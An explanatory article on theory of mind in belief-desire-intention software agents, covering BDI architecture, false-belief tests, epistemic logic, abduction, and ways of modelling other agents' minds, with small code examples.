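# Theory of mind in belief-desire-intention agents

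## BDI agents, theory of mind and abduction: the basic ideas

A belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent is a computer program that chooses its actions from an explicit store of beliefs, a set of goals (the "desires") and the plans it has adopted (the "intentions"). Researchers in artificial intelligence developed the design in the 1980s and 1990s for jobs such as air-traffic management, where a program has to keep acting while conditions change. Many BDI agents share their surroundings with other agents, human or artificial, and do better if they have some model of what the others believe and want. Psychologists use the term "theory of mind" for the ability to form and use such a model.

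A BDI agent can use a model of another agent's mind to choose an action, such as telling a lie the other agent will accept or giving an explanation that fills a gap in the other's knowledge. It can also use the model to infer the beliefs and goals behind something the other agent has done, and sometimes, from those, a fact about the world that only the other agent could see. This second use involves abduction, which means reasoning from an observation to a hypothesis that would explain it. An agent choosing an action reasons mostly forwards, from what it might do to how the other would respond, and uses abduction, if at all, to find a plan.

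### BDI agents

The philosopher Michael Bratman formulated the underlying theory in the 1980s as an account of human practical reasoning. *The Belief-Desire-Intention Ontology for modelling mental reality and agency* (Zuppiroli, Longo and colleagues, 2025) summarises its central claim that beliefs and desires lead to an intention, which directly causes the action. Bratman held that intentions have a role that no combination of beliefs and desires can fill. The lecture slides for the textbook *An Introduction to Multiagent Systems* quote his example of an afternoon's basketball. Someone who merely wants to play may end up acting on a different desire, whereas someone who intends to play has settled the question and normally just goes when the afternoon comes. Intentions therefore have to be consistent with one another, although desires may conflict.

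Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff turned this into software, and their paper *BDI Agents* (1995) gives an engineering reason for storing intentions separately. A system that assigns landing times to aircraft needs beliefs, because no single reading gives it the whole wind field, and a record of its objectives, which may not all be achievable together. If the wind shifts after the system has picked the best landing sequence, then under decision theory it should choose again from scratch, but choosing takes time, and the wind may shift again meanwhile. An ordinary computer program would run the old sequence to the end, even if it no longer worked. Rao and Georgeff's solution is to store the result of the last choice as an intention and reconsider it only when something significant changes.

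Their example was OASIS, a system then on trial at Sydney airport with live radar data. It ran up to seventy or eighty agents at once, one for each arriving aircraft plus several with general duties. The agent that set the landing order kept to it until it believed either that every aircraft had landed or that the next one could not make its assigned time. A change in the wind alone did not make it reconsider. Rao and Georgeff call this single-minded commitment. A "blindly committed" agent would refuse any new belief or desire that conflicted with its commitments, and an "open-minded" one would give up a commitment when either its beliefs or its desires changed.

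Rao and Georgeff also built a formal logic of the three attitudes, but an agent could not run on it, since proving a theorem can take an unlimited amount of time and aircraft keep arriving in the meantime. The working systems instead stored simple facts about the current state of the world, with no "or" or "if", and kept practical know-how in a library of ready-made plans. Rao (1996) then set out AgentSpeak(L), a small programming language with exact rules for how such an agent runs. Jason, a Java-based platform, executes an extended version of AgentSpeak in which the belief base (the store of what the agent currently holds true) can contain general rules as well as facts. Its developers still maintain it and released version 3.3 in February 2024 (Jason, 2024).

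An AgentSpeak program consists largely of plan rules. Here is one, adapted from a thirsty man called John in Singh, Rao and Georgeff's *Formal Methods in DAI*, a textbook chapter on the logic of agents:

```
+!quench_thirst : have(glass) <- open(tap); drink(water).
```

The plan means "When I acquire the goal of quenching my thirst, and I believe that I have a glass, I open the tap and then drink the water." The part before the colon is the trigger, where the plus sign means "acquire" and the exclamation mark means "goal". The part between the colon and the arrow is the context, a condition on the agent's beliefs. The rest is the body, the steps to carry out.

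The agent applies its rules in a cycle that it repeats for as long as it runs. One turn goes as follows.

1. *Perceive.* The agent collects a list of percepts, which are short symbolic statements such as `have(glass)`, from its sensors or from a simulated environment.
2. *Update beliefs.* It compares the list with its belief base. As the University of Liverpool's lecture slides on Jason describe the default method, the agent adds whatever is new and removes perceived beliefs that no longer appear on the list. Each change produces an event.
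3. *Select an event.* New goals produce events too, and the agent takes one event from the queue.
4. *Find plan rules.* It gathers the rules whose trigger matches the event and keeps those whose context follows from its beliefs.
5. *Adopt an intention.* It picks one of the remaining rules and commits itself to the body.
6. *Execute a step.* It picks one of its current intentions and carries out the next item, which may be an action, a change of belief, or a subgoal that becomes a new event.

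The first two stages make up the sensing step. The deliberation step runs from selecting an event to choosing which intention to advance.

John's case takes several turns. He has a second plan for the same goal, to get a bottle of soda and drink it. Both plans fit, and in Singh, Rao and Georgeff's trace he happens to adopt the soda plan. Its first item is a subgoal, so he does nothing visible on this turn. On the next turn, the subgoal triggers a rule for getting soda, and he opens the refrigerator but finds none. He drops the intention, but he is still thirsty, so the goal returns to the queue as an event, and this time he adopts the plan to drink from the tap. When several rules fit, a simple agent chooses at random. A more elaborate agent has further plans for choosing between plans, and it does its lengthy deliberation in those.

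A designer can add theory of mind to a BDI agent in two places, the sensing step and the deliberation step. An agent that learns from what others do needs a sensing step that can derive several new beliefs from one observed action. Choosing words for their effect on a listener takes extra work in the deliberation step.

The design also keeps the agent's reasons in a form that people and other programs can read. Rao and Georgeff mention an air-combat simulator that modelled pilots' reasoning with rules written in FORTRAN. Changing the tactics used to take two months, but it took less than a day after the developers rewrote the rules as plans. An observer that has another agent's plan rules can also use them to work out why that agent acted. Recent agents do not always keep their reasons this readable. Agiollo and Omicini (2025), in *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention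 Agents*, report that dozens of new frameworks a year combine BDI agents with machine learning, but they complain that many builders of agents based on language models now dispense with explicit beliefs and goals.

### Theory of mind

The standard test of theory of mind in psychology concerns false beliefs. Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner introduced it in 1983, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory of Mind* describes the best-known version. A child watches two puppets, Sally and Anne. Sally puts a toy in a basket and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves the toy to a box. When Sally comes back, the experimenter asks the child where Sally will look for the toy. Children of four or five usually answer "in the basket", but many three-year-olds point to the box.

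Sally's belief has to be false for the test to work. If Anne had left the toy alone, a child could answer correctly by reporting where the toy was, without considering what Sally believes. Once Anne has moved it, the child's knowledge and Sally's belief lead to different answers.

The ability seems to be partly separate from general intelligence. Simon Baron-Cohen, Uta Frith and Alan Leslie gave the test in 1985 to typically developing four-year-olds, to children with Down syndrome aged about ten, and to autistic children aged about twelve. The first two groups passed at nearly the same rate, 85% and 86%, although the children with Down syndrome had an average IQ of 64. Of the autistic children, whose average IQ was 82, only 20% passed. (Psychologists no longer regard a deficit in theory of mind as the whole explanation of autism.)

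Researchers disagree about how early the ability appears. Experiments that record infants' spontaneous reactions, instead of asking them a question, suggest that children of about fifteen months already expect people to act on false beliefs. Ted Ruffman and Perner replied that the infants might have no idea of belief and might simply be using the rule that people look for things where they last saw them. The same doubt can arise about a program, which might correctly predict that Sally will go to the basket without representing her belief.

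Logicians have a compact notation for such beliefs. B_i p means "agent i believes that p". A child who passes the test holds two beliefs at once:

- B_child in(toy, box)
- B_child B_Sally in(toy, basket)

The second has the form B_i B_j p, "i believes that j believes that p", and is a first-order statement of theory of mind. Adding another operator gives a second-order statement, B_i B_j B_k p, such as "the child believes that Anne believes that Sally believes the toy is in the basket". The outermost operator stands for the reasoner's own belief and does not count toward the order, so a statement of order n contains n + 1 operators. An agent can appear twice in the chain. For example, B_i B_j B_i p means that i believes that j believes that i believes p, and a liar has to keep track of beliefs of this kind.

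The usual meaning of the operator goes through possible situations: B_i p is true when p holds in every situation that i considers possible. Rao and Georgeff adopt the standard set of principles for belief, which logicians label KD45 after its four axioms:

- K: B_i (p → q) → (B_i p → B_i q). The agent believes what follows from its beliefs.
- D: B_i p → ¬B_i ¬p. It does not believe both a statement and its negation.
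- 4: B_i p → B_i B_i p. If it believes something, it believes that it does.
- 5: ¬B_i p → B_i ¬B_i p. If it does not believe something, it believes that it does not.

A fifth principle, B_i p → p, would make every belief true. Logics of knowledge include it, but a logic of belief has to leave it out, because otherwise Sally's false belief would be a contradiction.

Under the first axiom, an agent believes every logical consequence of its beliefs, but no real person or program draws all those consequences. Singh, Rao and Georgeff discuss this as the problem of logical omniscience. In practice, a BDI agent believes what its belief base contains and whatever it can derive in the time it has. A model of another agent's beliefs has the same limits.

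This notation does not explain how anyone arrives at B_i B_j p. Philosophers and psychologists have two main answers for human beings. One is theory-theory, which holds that we understand other minds by applying general rules about how minds work, much as we apply rules of thumb about how objects fall. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* gives an example of such a rule, for predicting what someone will do on losing a credit card. Roughly, if a person believes that something bad will follow unless she does x, wants to avoid it, and does not expect x to bring on anything worse, then she will probably do x. Supporters disagree about where the rules come from. Some think that children revise them against evidence, as scientists revise theories, and others think that the rules belong to an inborn mental module that matures in early childhood.

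Simulation theory, which Robert Gordon and Jane Heal proposed independently in 1986, replaces the rules with the simulator's own decision-making. The simulator creates pretend beliefs and desires that match the other person's, makes a decision based on them without acting on it, and attributes that decision to the other person. To predict where Sally will look, a child sets aside what he knows about Anne's trick and asks himself where he would look.

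The false-belief test does not decide between simulation theory and theory-theory, since both can explain why three-year-olds fail it. According to simulation theory, people start from their own view of the world and adjust it to represent someone else's, which three-year-olds do not yet do. Leslie, on the theory-theory side, holds that the mind by default attributes to others a belief that matches reality, and that three-year-olds cannot yet suppress this default.

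Simulation theorists argue that their account is more economical, because our own thinking already follows the rules of practical reasoning and storing a second copy of them as a theory about other people would be wasteful. Stephen Stich and Shaun Nichols answered with an argument from error. A simulation should go wrong only if the other person's decision-making differs from one's own, or if the pretend beliefs and desires do not match the real ones. Yet in some experiments people systematically mispredict others when neither cause seems likely. A faulty or incomplete theory would easily explain such mistakes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the force of this objection is unclear because critics have questioned both the experiments' methods and their interpretation. Many researchers now expect that people use both theory and simulation, which the Internet Encyclopedia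 of Philosophy describes as an emerging consensus. Designers of software agents face the same choice between writing rules about other agents and letting an agent run its own reasoning from another's position.

### Abduction

Suppose you know that if it rains, the grass gets wet. You hear rain in the night and conclude that the grass is wet. This is deduction, in which you infer q from "if p then q" and p. If the premises are true, the conclusion must be true, and nothing you learn later can invalidate the inference as long as you keep the premises.

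Now suppose you slept soundly and see in the morning that the grass is wet. You conclude that it rained. Inferring p from "if p then q" and q in this way is called abduction. It would be a fallacy as deduction, because a lawn sprinkler could also have wet the grass, but it is still useful if you treat the conclusion as a hypothesis.

Abduction also differs from induction, which generalises from many observations. An inductive reasoner might infer the rule that rain wets grass. An abductive reasoner already has that rule and uses it to infer a particular fact, that it rained last night.

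A program needs a more exact account. In logic programming, a style of programming in which the program is a set of logical rules and facts, an abductive logic program is a triple ⟨T, A, IC⟩:

- T is the logic program itself, which holds what the reasoner knows about the domain.
- A is a set of abducibles, the statements that the reasoner may assume without proof. No abducible may be the conclusion of a rule in T.
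- IC is a set of integrity constraints, conditions that no acceptable explanation may violate.

An explanation of an observation Q is a set Δ of abducibles that, together with T, entails Q (T ∪ Δ ⊨ Q) and does not violate any constraint in IC.

For the lawn, T contains three rules, which Prolog-style notation writes with the conclusion first:

```
wet(grass) :- rain.
wet(grass) :- sprinkler.
wet(road)  :- rain.
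```

The abducibles are `rain` and `sprinkler`. The only constraint is that the road cannot be both wet and dry. The observation is `wet(grass)`. To find explanations, the program works backwards from the observation, looking for rules that conclude `wet(grass)`. The first rule requires `rain`. The program cannot prove `rain`, but `rain` is an abducible, so the program assumes it and then checks the constraint. The second rule leads to `sprinkler` in the same way.

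Three sets meet both conditions: {rain}, {sprinkler} and {rain, sprinkler}. The third contains an unnecessary assumption, since either rain or the sprinkler alone would explain the wet grass. Most accounts of abduction therefore require explanations to be minimal, meaning that removing any assumption would leave the observation unexplained. This rules out the third set. To choose between the other two, the reasoner needs a further standard, which depends on the domain. For example, rain might be more probable in November. A cautious reasoner can decline to choose and believe only that it rained or the sprinkler was on.

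Then you look over the fence and see that the road is dry, so you add `dry(road)` to T. Assuming `rain` now violates the constraint, because the third rule derives `wet(road)` from it. The only explanation left is {sprinkler}. If you had already concluded that it rained, you have to retract that conclusion, even though every rule you used is still true and the grass is still wet.

Logicians read the second condition in two ways. The stricter reading requires the program and the explanation together to entail the constraints, while the weaker one requires only that they be consistent with the constraints. The readings differ when information is missing. For example, suppose a constraint says that if it rained, the gutters are full, and the reasoner knows nothing about the gutters. Then {rain} fails the stricter reading because nothing establishes that the gutters are full, but it satisfies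 the weaker one because nothing establishes that they aren't. An agent that sees only part of its surroundings will usually want the weaker reading, because the stricter one would make it reject most of the available explanations.

A BDI agent that stores explanations among its beliefs has to decide which ones to add and when to drop them. If the agent can already derive everything in an explanation, there is no point in adding it. If the explanation contradicts something in the belief base, the agent must give up one of the two. Even a sound explanation can become outdated. The ordinary sensing step removes a perceived belief when the percept disappears, but a belief reached by abduction, such as the belief that it rained, never had a percept, so the agent needs a separate procedure for dropping it.

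Abduction can be applied to a person, as it was to the lawn, to infer what that person wants and believes. Mary hears John open the kitchen tap, and she knows his plan rules. Under one rule, he opens the tap when he wants to quench his thirst and believes that he has a glass. Under another, he opens it when he wants to wash his hands. The rules serve as T, John's possible goals and beliefs are the abducibles, and the sound of the tap is the observation. Mary has two explanations. If she can rule out the second, perhaps because he has just washed his hands, she can infer that he wants to quench his thirst and believes he has a glass. If she also assumes that his belief is correct, she may conclude that there is a glass in the kitchen, even though she cannot see it.

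## How an agent stores or simulates another agent's mind

Mary could work out what John believed about the glass because she already knew his plan rules. A program in her place has to store that knowledge. It can write statements about John into its own belief base, next to its beliefs about the kitchen. It can give John a belief base, goals and plans, and run them to make a prediction. Or it can keep no model of John and work out his view of things each time it needs it. The choice affects how much the agent has to store, how long it takes to reason, and how much work the programmer has to do.

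### Statements in the agent's own belief base

In the simplest design, Mary's belief base contains an entry such as `believes(john, have(glass))`. Everything in the base is something Mary believes, so the entry needs no outer operator and stands for B_Mary B_John have(glass), a first-order statement. Sarkadi, Panisson and colleagues (2019) define theory of mind in this way in *Modelling Deception Using Theory of Mind in Multi-Agent Systems*, as the beliefs one agent has about another agent's beliefs.

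Negation needs care because it can go outside or inside `believes`. Here a is Mary, b is John, and p is the statement that the shop is shut.

| In a's belief base | What it means |
|---|---|
| `believes(b, p)` | a believes that b thinks the shop is shut |
| `believes(b, ¬p)` | a believes that b thinks the shop is open |
| `¬believes(b, p)` | a believes that b does not think the shop is shut; he may think it open or have no view |
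| `¬believes(b, p)` and `¬believes(b, ¬p)` | a believes that b is ignorant of whether the shop is shut |
| none of these | a has no view about what b believes |

It is easy to confuse Mary's not knowing whether John believes p with Mary's believing that John is ignorant of p. Written out in full, they are:

- a does not know whether b believes p: ¬B_a B_b p ∧ ¬B_a ¬B_b p
- a believes that b is ignorant of p: B_a (¬B_b p ∧ ¬B_b ¬p)

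These cannot both be true. If Mary believes that John is ignorant of p, then she believes in particular that he does not believe p, which is B_a ¬B_b p, and the first formula denies this. The difference also affects what she does next. If she does not know what John thinks about the shop, she might ask him, but if she thinks he has no view, she might inform him or, if she is dishonest, lie to him.

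Logic programs commonly treat a statement as false when they fail to derive it, a convention known as negation as failure. Under that convention, the query "does John not believe p?" succeeds both when Mary has good reason to think he doesn't and when she has never considered the matter, so a carelessly written program does not distinguish the two cases. In Jason, `not` means that the agent cannot derive a statement, and `~` means that it believes the statement to be false. Sarkadi and colleagues let their agents use negation as failure but represent ignorance with a separate operator.

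An agent can also use numbers to distinguish its uncertainty about what another agent believes from the other agent's own uncertainty. In *A logical model of Theory of Mind for virtual agents*, Belkaid and Sabouret (2014) designed a virtual recruiter for practising job interviews and gave every belief a degree of certainty between 0 and 1. The degree is the share of the situations an agent considers possible in which the belief is true. For example, Mary can be 50% certain that John is sure the shop is shut, or fully certain that John is 50% certain it is shut.

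Neither notation distinguishes someone who knows that he doesn't know something from someone who has never thought about it. The standard axioms rule out the second case, since under axiom 5 anyone who lacks a belief also believes that he lacks it. Sarkadi and colleagues need both kinds of ignorance, because the target of their deceiver knows that he is missing one piece of information, and so asks for it, but is unaware of the false conclusion that the answer will lead him to. Their list of what the agents can do includes axiom 4 but not axiom 5.

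An agent updates such a model from the messages it sends and receives. Sarkadi and colleagues use what they call a trust rule, under which an agent will believe p if another agent tells it p. After telling John that the shop is shut, Mary therefore deletes any entry about his ignorance and adds `believes(john, shut(shop))`. If John thinks she is sincere, he can add both `shut(shop)` and `believes(mary, shut(shop))`. People mostly ask about things they do not know, so if John instead asks whether the shop is shut, Mary can record that he does not know and wants to find out.

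The trust rule is a default and can fail. In the same model, a listener who distrusts the speaker takes the answer as a reason to believe the opposite. A speaker who overestimates the listener's trust will then wrongly record that the listener believes the answer.

Mary can also record how John reasons. An entry of the form `believes(b, inference(q, p))` means that b would conclude q from p. Suppose she knows that John expects the shop to be shut on public holidays, and she has just told him that today is one:

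```
believes(john, inference(shut(shop), holiday)).
believes(john, holiday).
believes(A, Q) :- believes(A, inference(Q, P)), believes(A, P).
```

Mary can derive from these lines that John now believes the shop is shut, although nobody told him so. This derivation depends on the third line. Mary's interpreter automatically applies her rules to her own beliefs, but it treats `believes(john, holiday)` as a plain fact and derives nothing from it unless somebody writes a rule for doing so.

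This design requires no change to the agent's reasoning cycle, and anyone can read the model, but the programmer has to write rules for every kind of reasoning that Mary attributes to John. Weighing goals against each other and choosing between plans would each need further rules, as would deeper nesting. If Mary wants to know what Anne thinks John will conclude, she can't use the third line, because both premises are now inside a `believes(anne, ...)`. She needs another version of the rule with one more layer of nesting.

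### A separate model for each agent

In a fuller design, an agent keeps a separate compartment for each other agent, with that agent's belief base, goals and plan rules. Mary can then predict what John will do as well as what he thinks. She can make this prediction in two ways.

Following theory-theory, the programmer writes rules about how John's mental states lead to action. One of them might be:

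```
will_do(A, open(tap)) :- wants(A, quench_thirst), believes(A, have(glass)).
```

Following simulation theory, the programmer copies John's own plan rule for drinking from the tap into his compartment. Mary's interpreter gives the compartment the goal of quenching thirst, runs its normal cycle there, and stops before executing any action. Mary's prediction is the first action the interpreter would have executed.

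This approach has the economy that simulation theorists claim for their account of people, but it has two problems. The interpreter must not execute the pretend actions, or Mary will turn on the tap herself. John's soda plan may also apply, and if the interpreter picks between the plans at random, a single run predicts only one of the things John might do. To find them all, Mary has to run every applicable plan.

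Mary's model of John also needs an initial set of beliefs. She could copy her own beliefs and remove whatever John cannot know, or start with nothing and add what he must know. Copying tends to credit him with too much knowledge, much as people often assume that others know what they know. Starting with nothing credits him with too little, and may leave out basic facts such as that water comes out of taps.

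Harbers, van den Bosch and Meyer (2009), in *Modeling agents with a theory of mind*, built both versions for virtual training. Computer-controlled colleagues or opponents take part in exercises such as firefighting or crisis management, and afterwards explain what they did. A trainee might respond slowly to an alarm because the incident is serious and he wants to choose a good strategy. A virtual colleague with a theory of mind might conclude from the delay that there is no hurry and prepare too slowly. Because it models the trainee's beliefs, it can later explain that it thought he considered the incident minor, which shows him how his behaviour looked to others.

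A journal article by Harbers, van den Bosch and Meyer (2012) reports a simulation study comparing agents with no theory of mind, agents with a model based on theory-theory, and agents with a model based on simulation theory. The agents with a theory of mind performed better than those without. The simulation-theory model had an advantage over the theory-theory model in the development of the agents.

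That result is narrower than a general finding that simulation works better. Belkaid and Sabouret, in what appears to be a description of this study, explain that its designers decided in advance on the course of events and the actions and explanations they wanted from the agents, then judged the models by whether they matched. This tests whether a design can produce the behaviour its makers intended, but not how accurately an agent infers what a real trainee is thinking, since a trainee follows no specification. One would also expect a preference for simulation on development grounds if one team writes all the characters, because simulation can reuse their existing plans.

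Belkaid and Sabouret combine theory and simulation in one reasoner. In their worked example, which uses theory, a woman chatting about her holidays could mention that she will visit her home town, or that she will visit both the town and her father. She remembers that her friend recently lost his own father, and she infers from an explicit rule, which she holds with 76% certainty, that someone in his position would want to avoid the subject. She attributes that wish to him, adopts it herself, and mentions only the town. The reasoner uses simulation for emotions. It generates the recruiter's own feelings from rules such as "an agent feels joy when it believes something has happened and values it". To estimate the candidate's feelings, it applies the same rules to the beliefs and attitudes it has attributed to the candidate.

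The recruiter was tested on thirty volunteers. One version chose questions to put candidates at ease, another chose embarrassing ones, and a third asked standard questions without aiming at any emotion. Volunteers reported more emotion overall with either of the first two versions than with the standard one. But the comforting and embarrassing versions did not differ significantly, and the comforting one raised reported embarrassment compared with the standard one. Choosing questions for their emotional impact evidently had some effect, but it is hard to argue that the recruiter produced the intended feelings. All three versions used the same theory-of-mind reasoner and differed only in their goals, so the experiment cannot show whether this design works better than a simpler one.

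### Building the model on demand

An agent that has a compartment for John's mind can place inside it a compartment for John's model of Anne. Tibor Bosse, Zulfiqar Memon and Jan Treur published a recursive BDI model of this sort in 2011, in which one agent reasons about another's reasoning and also describes it in BDI terms. Since each modelled agent has the same structure as the agent modelling it, the nesting can in principle continue to any depth that storage allows.

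A viewpoint is the sequence of agents through whose eyes an observer looks, so [j, m] means "m as j sees m". The observer has one model for each viewpoint. With n agents, the first member of the sequence can be any of the n − 1 agents other than the observer. Each later member can be any agent except the one just before it, because j's view of j's own beliefs adds nothing new. This also leaves n − 1 choices, including the observer itself, as in "what j thinks I believe". There are therefore (n − 1)^k models of order k, where k is the length of the sequence.

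In a group of five agents, each agent can model 4 first-order viewpoints, 16 second-order and 64 third-order. An agent that keeps a ready-made belief base for each viewpoint stores 84, besides its own. If all five agents do this, the group stores 420. In a group of ten, each agent needs 9 + 81 + 729 = 819.

Keeping the models current doubles the work. If everyone hears an announcement and can see that everyone else hears it, an agent with 84 stored models has to add the news to each one separately.

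An agent can also simulate other agents' beliefs when needed instead of storing them. It keeps only its own belief base and some rules about what others can see and know. To reason from the view of another agent, John, it sets its own beliefs aside and temporarily replaces them with the beliefs it infers John would hold. To go one order deeper, it uses this temporary belief base to infer what John thinks a third agent, Anne, believes. When it finishes, it discards the temporary beliefs and restores its own.

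The puppet show from the false-belief test can serve as an example. Here is part of what the child might store:

```
last_saw(sally, in(toy, basket)).
last_saw(anne,  in(toy, box)).
watched(anne, sally).
believes(X, P)              :- last_saw(X, P).
believes(Y, last_saw(X, P)) :- watched(Y, X), last_saw(X, P).
```

The fourth line means that people keep believing what they last saw. The fifth means that anyone who watched a person look at something knows what that person saw. To take Sally's viewpoint, the child queries `believes(sally, P)` and gets one answer, `in(toy, basket)`. This answer becomes the whole temporary base, and a reasoner working from it would look in the basket.

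To work out where Anne expects Sally to look, the child queries `believes(anne, P)` and gets two answers, `in(toy, box)` and `last_saw(sally, in(toy, basket))`. The child makes these the temporary base, copies over the two rules, assuming that Anne also knows them, and queries `believes(sally, P)`. The answer is again `in(toy, basket)`. The child has derived the second-order belief B_child B_Anne B_Sally in(toy, basket) using only one temporary base at a time.

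This takes extra computing time, because reaching a viewpoint of order k requires k rounds of queries, each of which collects everything the next agent would believe. With five agents, one that visited all 84 viewpoints separately would need 4 × 1 + 16 × 2 + 64 × 3 = 228 rounds. It could cut this to 84 by extending each viewpoint from the one before it, but it would then have to keep up to three temporary bases at a time. In practice, an agent rarely needs all the viewpoints. To interpret something John has just done, it needs only John's viewpoint, which takes one round.

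Building models on demand therefore suits an agent that observes a lot but consults its models only occasionally. Storing them is better if the agent constantly consults the same few models while little else changes.

An agent that builds its model of another mind on demand avoids storing many copies of the same facts, but it still has to remember the history that made people's beliefs differ. If it considers only what others can see at this moment, it will fail the false-belief test, since Sally is out of the room and can see neither the basket nor the box. The child passes because the child's belief base contains a record of what Sally saw before she left. Similarly, an observer modeling John has to keep some record of anything in his mind that did not come from the present scene, whether it came from an earlier conversation or from something the observer inferred about him yesterday. Otherwise,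 the observer will leave it out the next time it rebuilds its model of John.

### Abstractions in place of single beliefs

All these designs represent beliefs individually. This is manageable when the other agents are puppets or programs with a few dozen relevant beliefs, but difficult when the agent works with a human colleague for months. Erdogan, Dignum and colleagues (2025) argue in *TOMA* that tracking every mental attitude of every person takes too much computation, and that much of what the agent accumulates will be useful only in particular situations. Their model condenses sets of beliefs into broader concepts, called abstractions, which the agent can use to decide what to do.

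Trust is their main example. A person deciding whether to rely on a colleague does not review everything she knows about him. She considers whether he is able, reliable and committed, and thereafter works with the result. TOMA has "abstraction rules" that do the same in epistemic logic, the logic of knowledge and belief. In the notation used above, a pair of such rules for an agent *a* working with a doctor *d* could look like this:

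```
trusts(a, d) :- able(d), reliable(d), committed(d).
trusts(d, a) :- believes(d, able(a)), believes(d, reliable(a)), believes(d, committed(a)).
```

The second rule uses theory of mind. If an agent can estimate how much the doctor trusts it, that estimate may explain why she never delegates certain tasks to it, and the agent may try to earn more trust.

Erdogan and colleagues give the example of a software doctor and a human doctor who diagnose a patient together. The human doctor interviews and examines him, and the software analyses the tests. She concludes that he has one disease, but the software's results point to another. She proposes disregarding the tests because examination findings like these nearly always mean the first disease. The software can insist, give way, warn her about the quality of a result, or suggest that they consult somebody else. Whether it trusts her judgement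 and whether she trusts the software's judgement both bear directly on that choice. The software can look up these two facts more quickly than everything it has recorded about her.

Social roles and norms can also trigger abstractions. People often trust a stranger because he is a doctor at a reputable hospital. Erdogan and colleagues prefer to write the rules by hand, partly because methods that learn whom to trust from data usually need many interactions, and a new colleague has not had any. Hand-written rules also let people inspect the grounds for trust. Erdogan and colleagues accept that their approach is less precise than probabilistic models of decision-making, but those models can require a lot of data and computing power.

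An abstraction saves effort by leaving out detail that sometimes matters. A doctor may be excellent at physical examinations and poor at reading scans, and the single label "trusted" would hide that. Erdogan and colleagues acknowledge that heavy reliance on abstractions can oversimplify. They add that abstractions may lag behind when circumstances change fast, and that they add unnecessary upkeep when circumstances hardly change. TOMA is therefore best seen as a layer on top of one of the other designs, because the agent still needs beliefs about the doctor from which to derive trust, and it needs to return to them when the abstraction fails.

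### What "theory" and "simulation" mean in a program

Builders of these systems borrow the terms "theory" and "simulation" from philosophy but define them in different ways. Sarkadi and colleagues use "theory" for the beliefs an agent already has about another agent's beliefs, and "simulation" for deriving new ones when the other agent receives information. Their deceptive agent uses both. Belkaid and Sabouret use "theory" for rules about how people think, and "simulation" for running the other's supposed mental states through the agent's own inference engine. Harbers and colleagues treat the two as alternative designs and compare them.

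The same program can therefore be classed as either simulation or theory. After Mary told John about the public holiday, she used an explicit rule to derive that he now thinks the shop is shut. This is simulation as Sarkadi and colleagues use the term, because she derived his new belief from a message, but it is theory as Belkaid and Sabouret use the term, because she applied a rule about how people reason.

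The distinction between theory and simulation is even less clear in BDI agents, because their plan rules are data that any compatible interpreter can run. If Mary's interpreter runs John's plan rules, her specific knowledge about John resembles a theory, but processing it with her own interpreter resembles simulation. Building John's viewpoint on demand also combines the two, because the observer uses rules about who saw what to work out John's beliefs, then applies its own reasoner to them.

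A programmer can still tell simulation from separate rules by changing the agent's own reasoner. Suppose Mary used to choose the first plan that fitted, and an update makes her choose the one that uses the fewest resources. The update also changes her predictions about John if she makes them by running his plans through her own interpreter, but not if she uses separate rules. In a team of identical programs that all receive the update, simulation keeps every agent's model of the others correct without extra work. If John is a human or a program from another company, simulation makes Mary worse at predicting him after the update, and she has no sign that anything is wrong.

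Stich and Nichols counted such a mismatch among the ways a simulation can fail. It is hard to establish whether this has happened in a person, but one can check by inspecting the software in an artificial agent. The labels alone provide little information about a system. A description is more useful if it specifies which parts of the reasoning the agent shares with its model of the other agent and which parts developers wrote separately.

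### How much each further order helps

Storage rises steeply with depth, so it matters how much an agent gains from the deeper orders. De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2014) studied this in *Agent-based models for higher-order theory of mind*, using software agents that negotiate trades. Agents with first-order theory of mind offered better trades. Second-order agents did better still because they considered others' possible competing offers. The gains diminished beyond the second order, which de Weerd and colleagues compare to findings in people.

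It is fairly clear why second-order theory of mind helps in this setting. When two buyers want the same item from a seller who will accept only one offer, a first-order buyer considers what the seller wants and makes an attractive offer. The rival has probably done the same, so neither buyer can tell in advance which offer will be better and win. A second-order buyer also considers what the rival believes the seller wants, predicts the rival's offer, and improves on it slightly. A third-order buyer would try to allow for a rival who reasons this way, which helps only if the rival actually does.

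People can use higher orders of theory of mind if they have a reason to. In *Training the use of theory of mind using artificial agents* (2019), human participants played the Mod game against software. Each player picks a number and scores by landing exactly one above the opponent, with the lowest number counting as one above the highest. Participants in other strategic games had used only low orders of theory of mind. In the Mod game, they adjusted to their opponent, and those who knew that they faced second- or third-order agents reasoned at up to the fourth order and scored higher as a result. The best order to use therefore depends partly on the order the other players are using. It may also depend on how predictable the environment is, since later simulations by de Weerd and colleagues found that higher orders help more when it is less predictable.

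Both games have fixed rules and a small set of moves, which Erdogan, Verbrugge and colleagues describe as typical of research on theory of mind in games. On a hospital ward, an agent can have beliefs about far more things, and an error in the first-order model carries over into every order built on it, so the number of useful orders could well be smaller there.

The negotiation results suggest that the second order is a reasonable limit for an agent that stores its models, because the gains begin to shrink at the third. With five agents, the first two orders take 20 belief bases, and the third adds 64, about three-quarters of the total. An agent that builds its models on demand does not have to fix a limit in advance. It can work at the first or second order most of the time and run an extra round of queries when an opponent turns out to be reasoning more deeply than expected.

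## Acting on a model of another mind and learning from it

Once an agent has a model of another agent, whether stored or built on demand, it can reason with that model in several directions. Suppose Ann takes an umbrella if she believes it is raining. As one of her plan rules, this would be:

```
+!go_out : raining <- take(umbrella); leave.
```

Ann's interpreter looks for `raining` in her own belief base, so she acts on what she believes about the weather, even if that belief is false. Her colleague Ben knows this rule. He works in a windowless room, where Ann keeps her umbrella.

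### Four uses of one rule

If Ben overhears Ann say on the phone that it is raining, he can apply the rule forwards and predict that she will come in for the umbrella. If he instead sees her come in and take it, he can reason backwards to the explanation that she believes it is raining. Ann sits by a window, so her belief is probably well founded, and Ben may then conclude that it is raining.

In the remaining use, Ben starts from what he wants Ann to do. He keeps tripping over the umbrella and would like her to take it away. He reasons backwards from that act and finds that he should get her to believe it is raining. He could raise the blind by her desk so she can see the rain, or lie to her if the day is dry. Either would work, because the rule depends only on her belief.

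| Use | What goes in | What comes out | Step of Ben's cycle | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting Ann | She believes it is raining | She will take the umbrella | Usually deliberation | She takes it |
| Explaining Ann | She took the umbrella | She believes it is raining | Sensing | She does believe it |
| Learning about the weather | She took the umbrella, and her belief is well founded | It is raining | Sensing | It is raining |
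| Influencing Ann | Ben wants her to take the umbrella | Get her to believe it is raining | Deliberation | She takes it |

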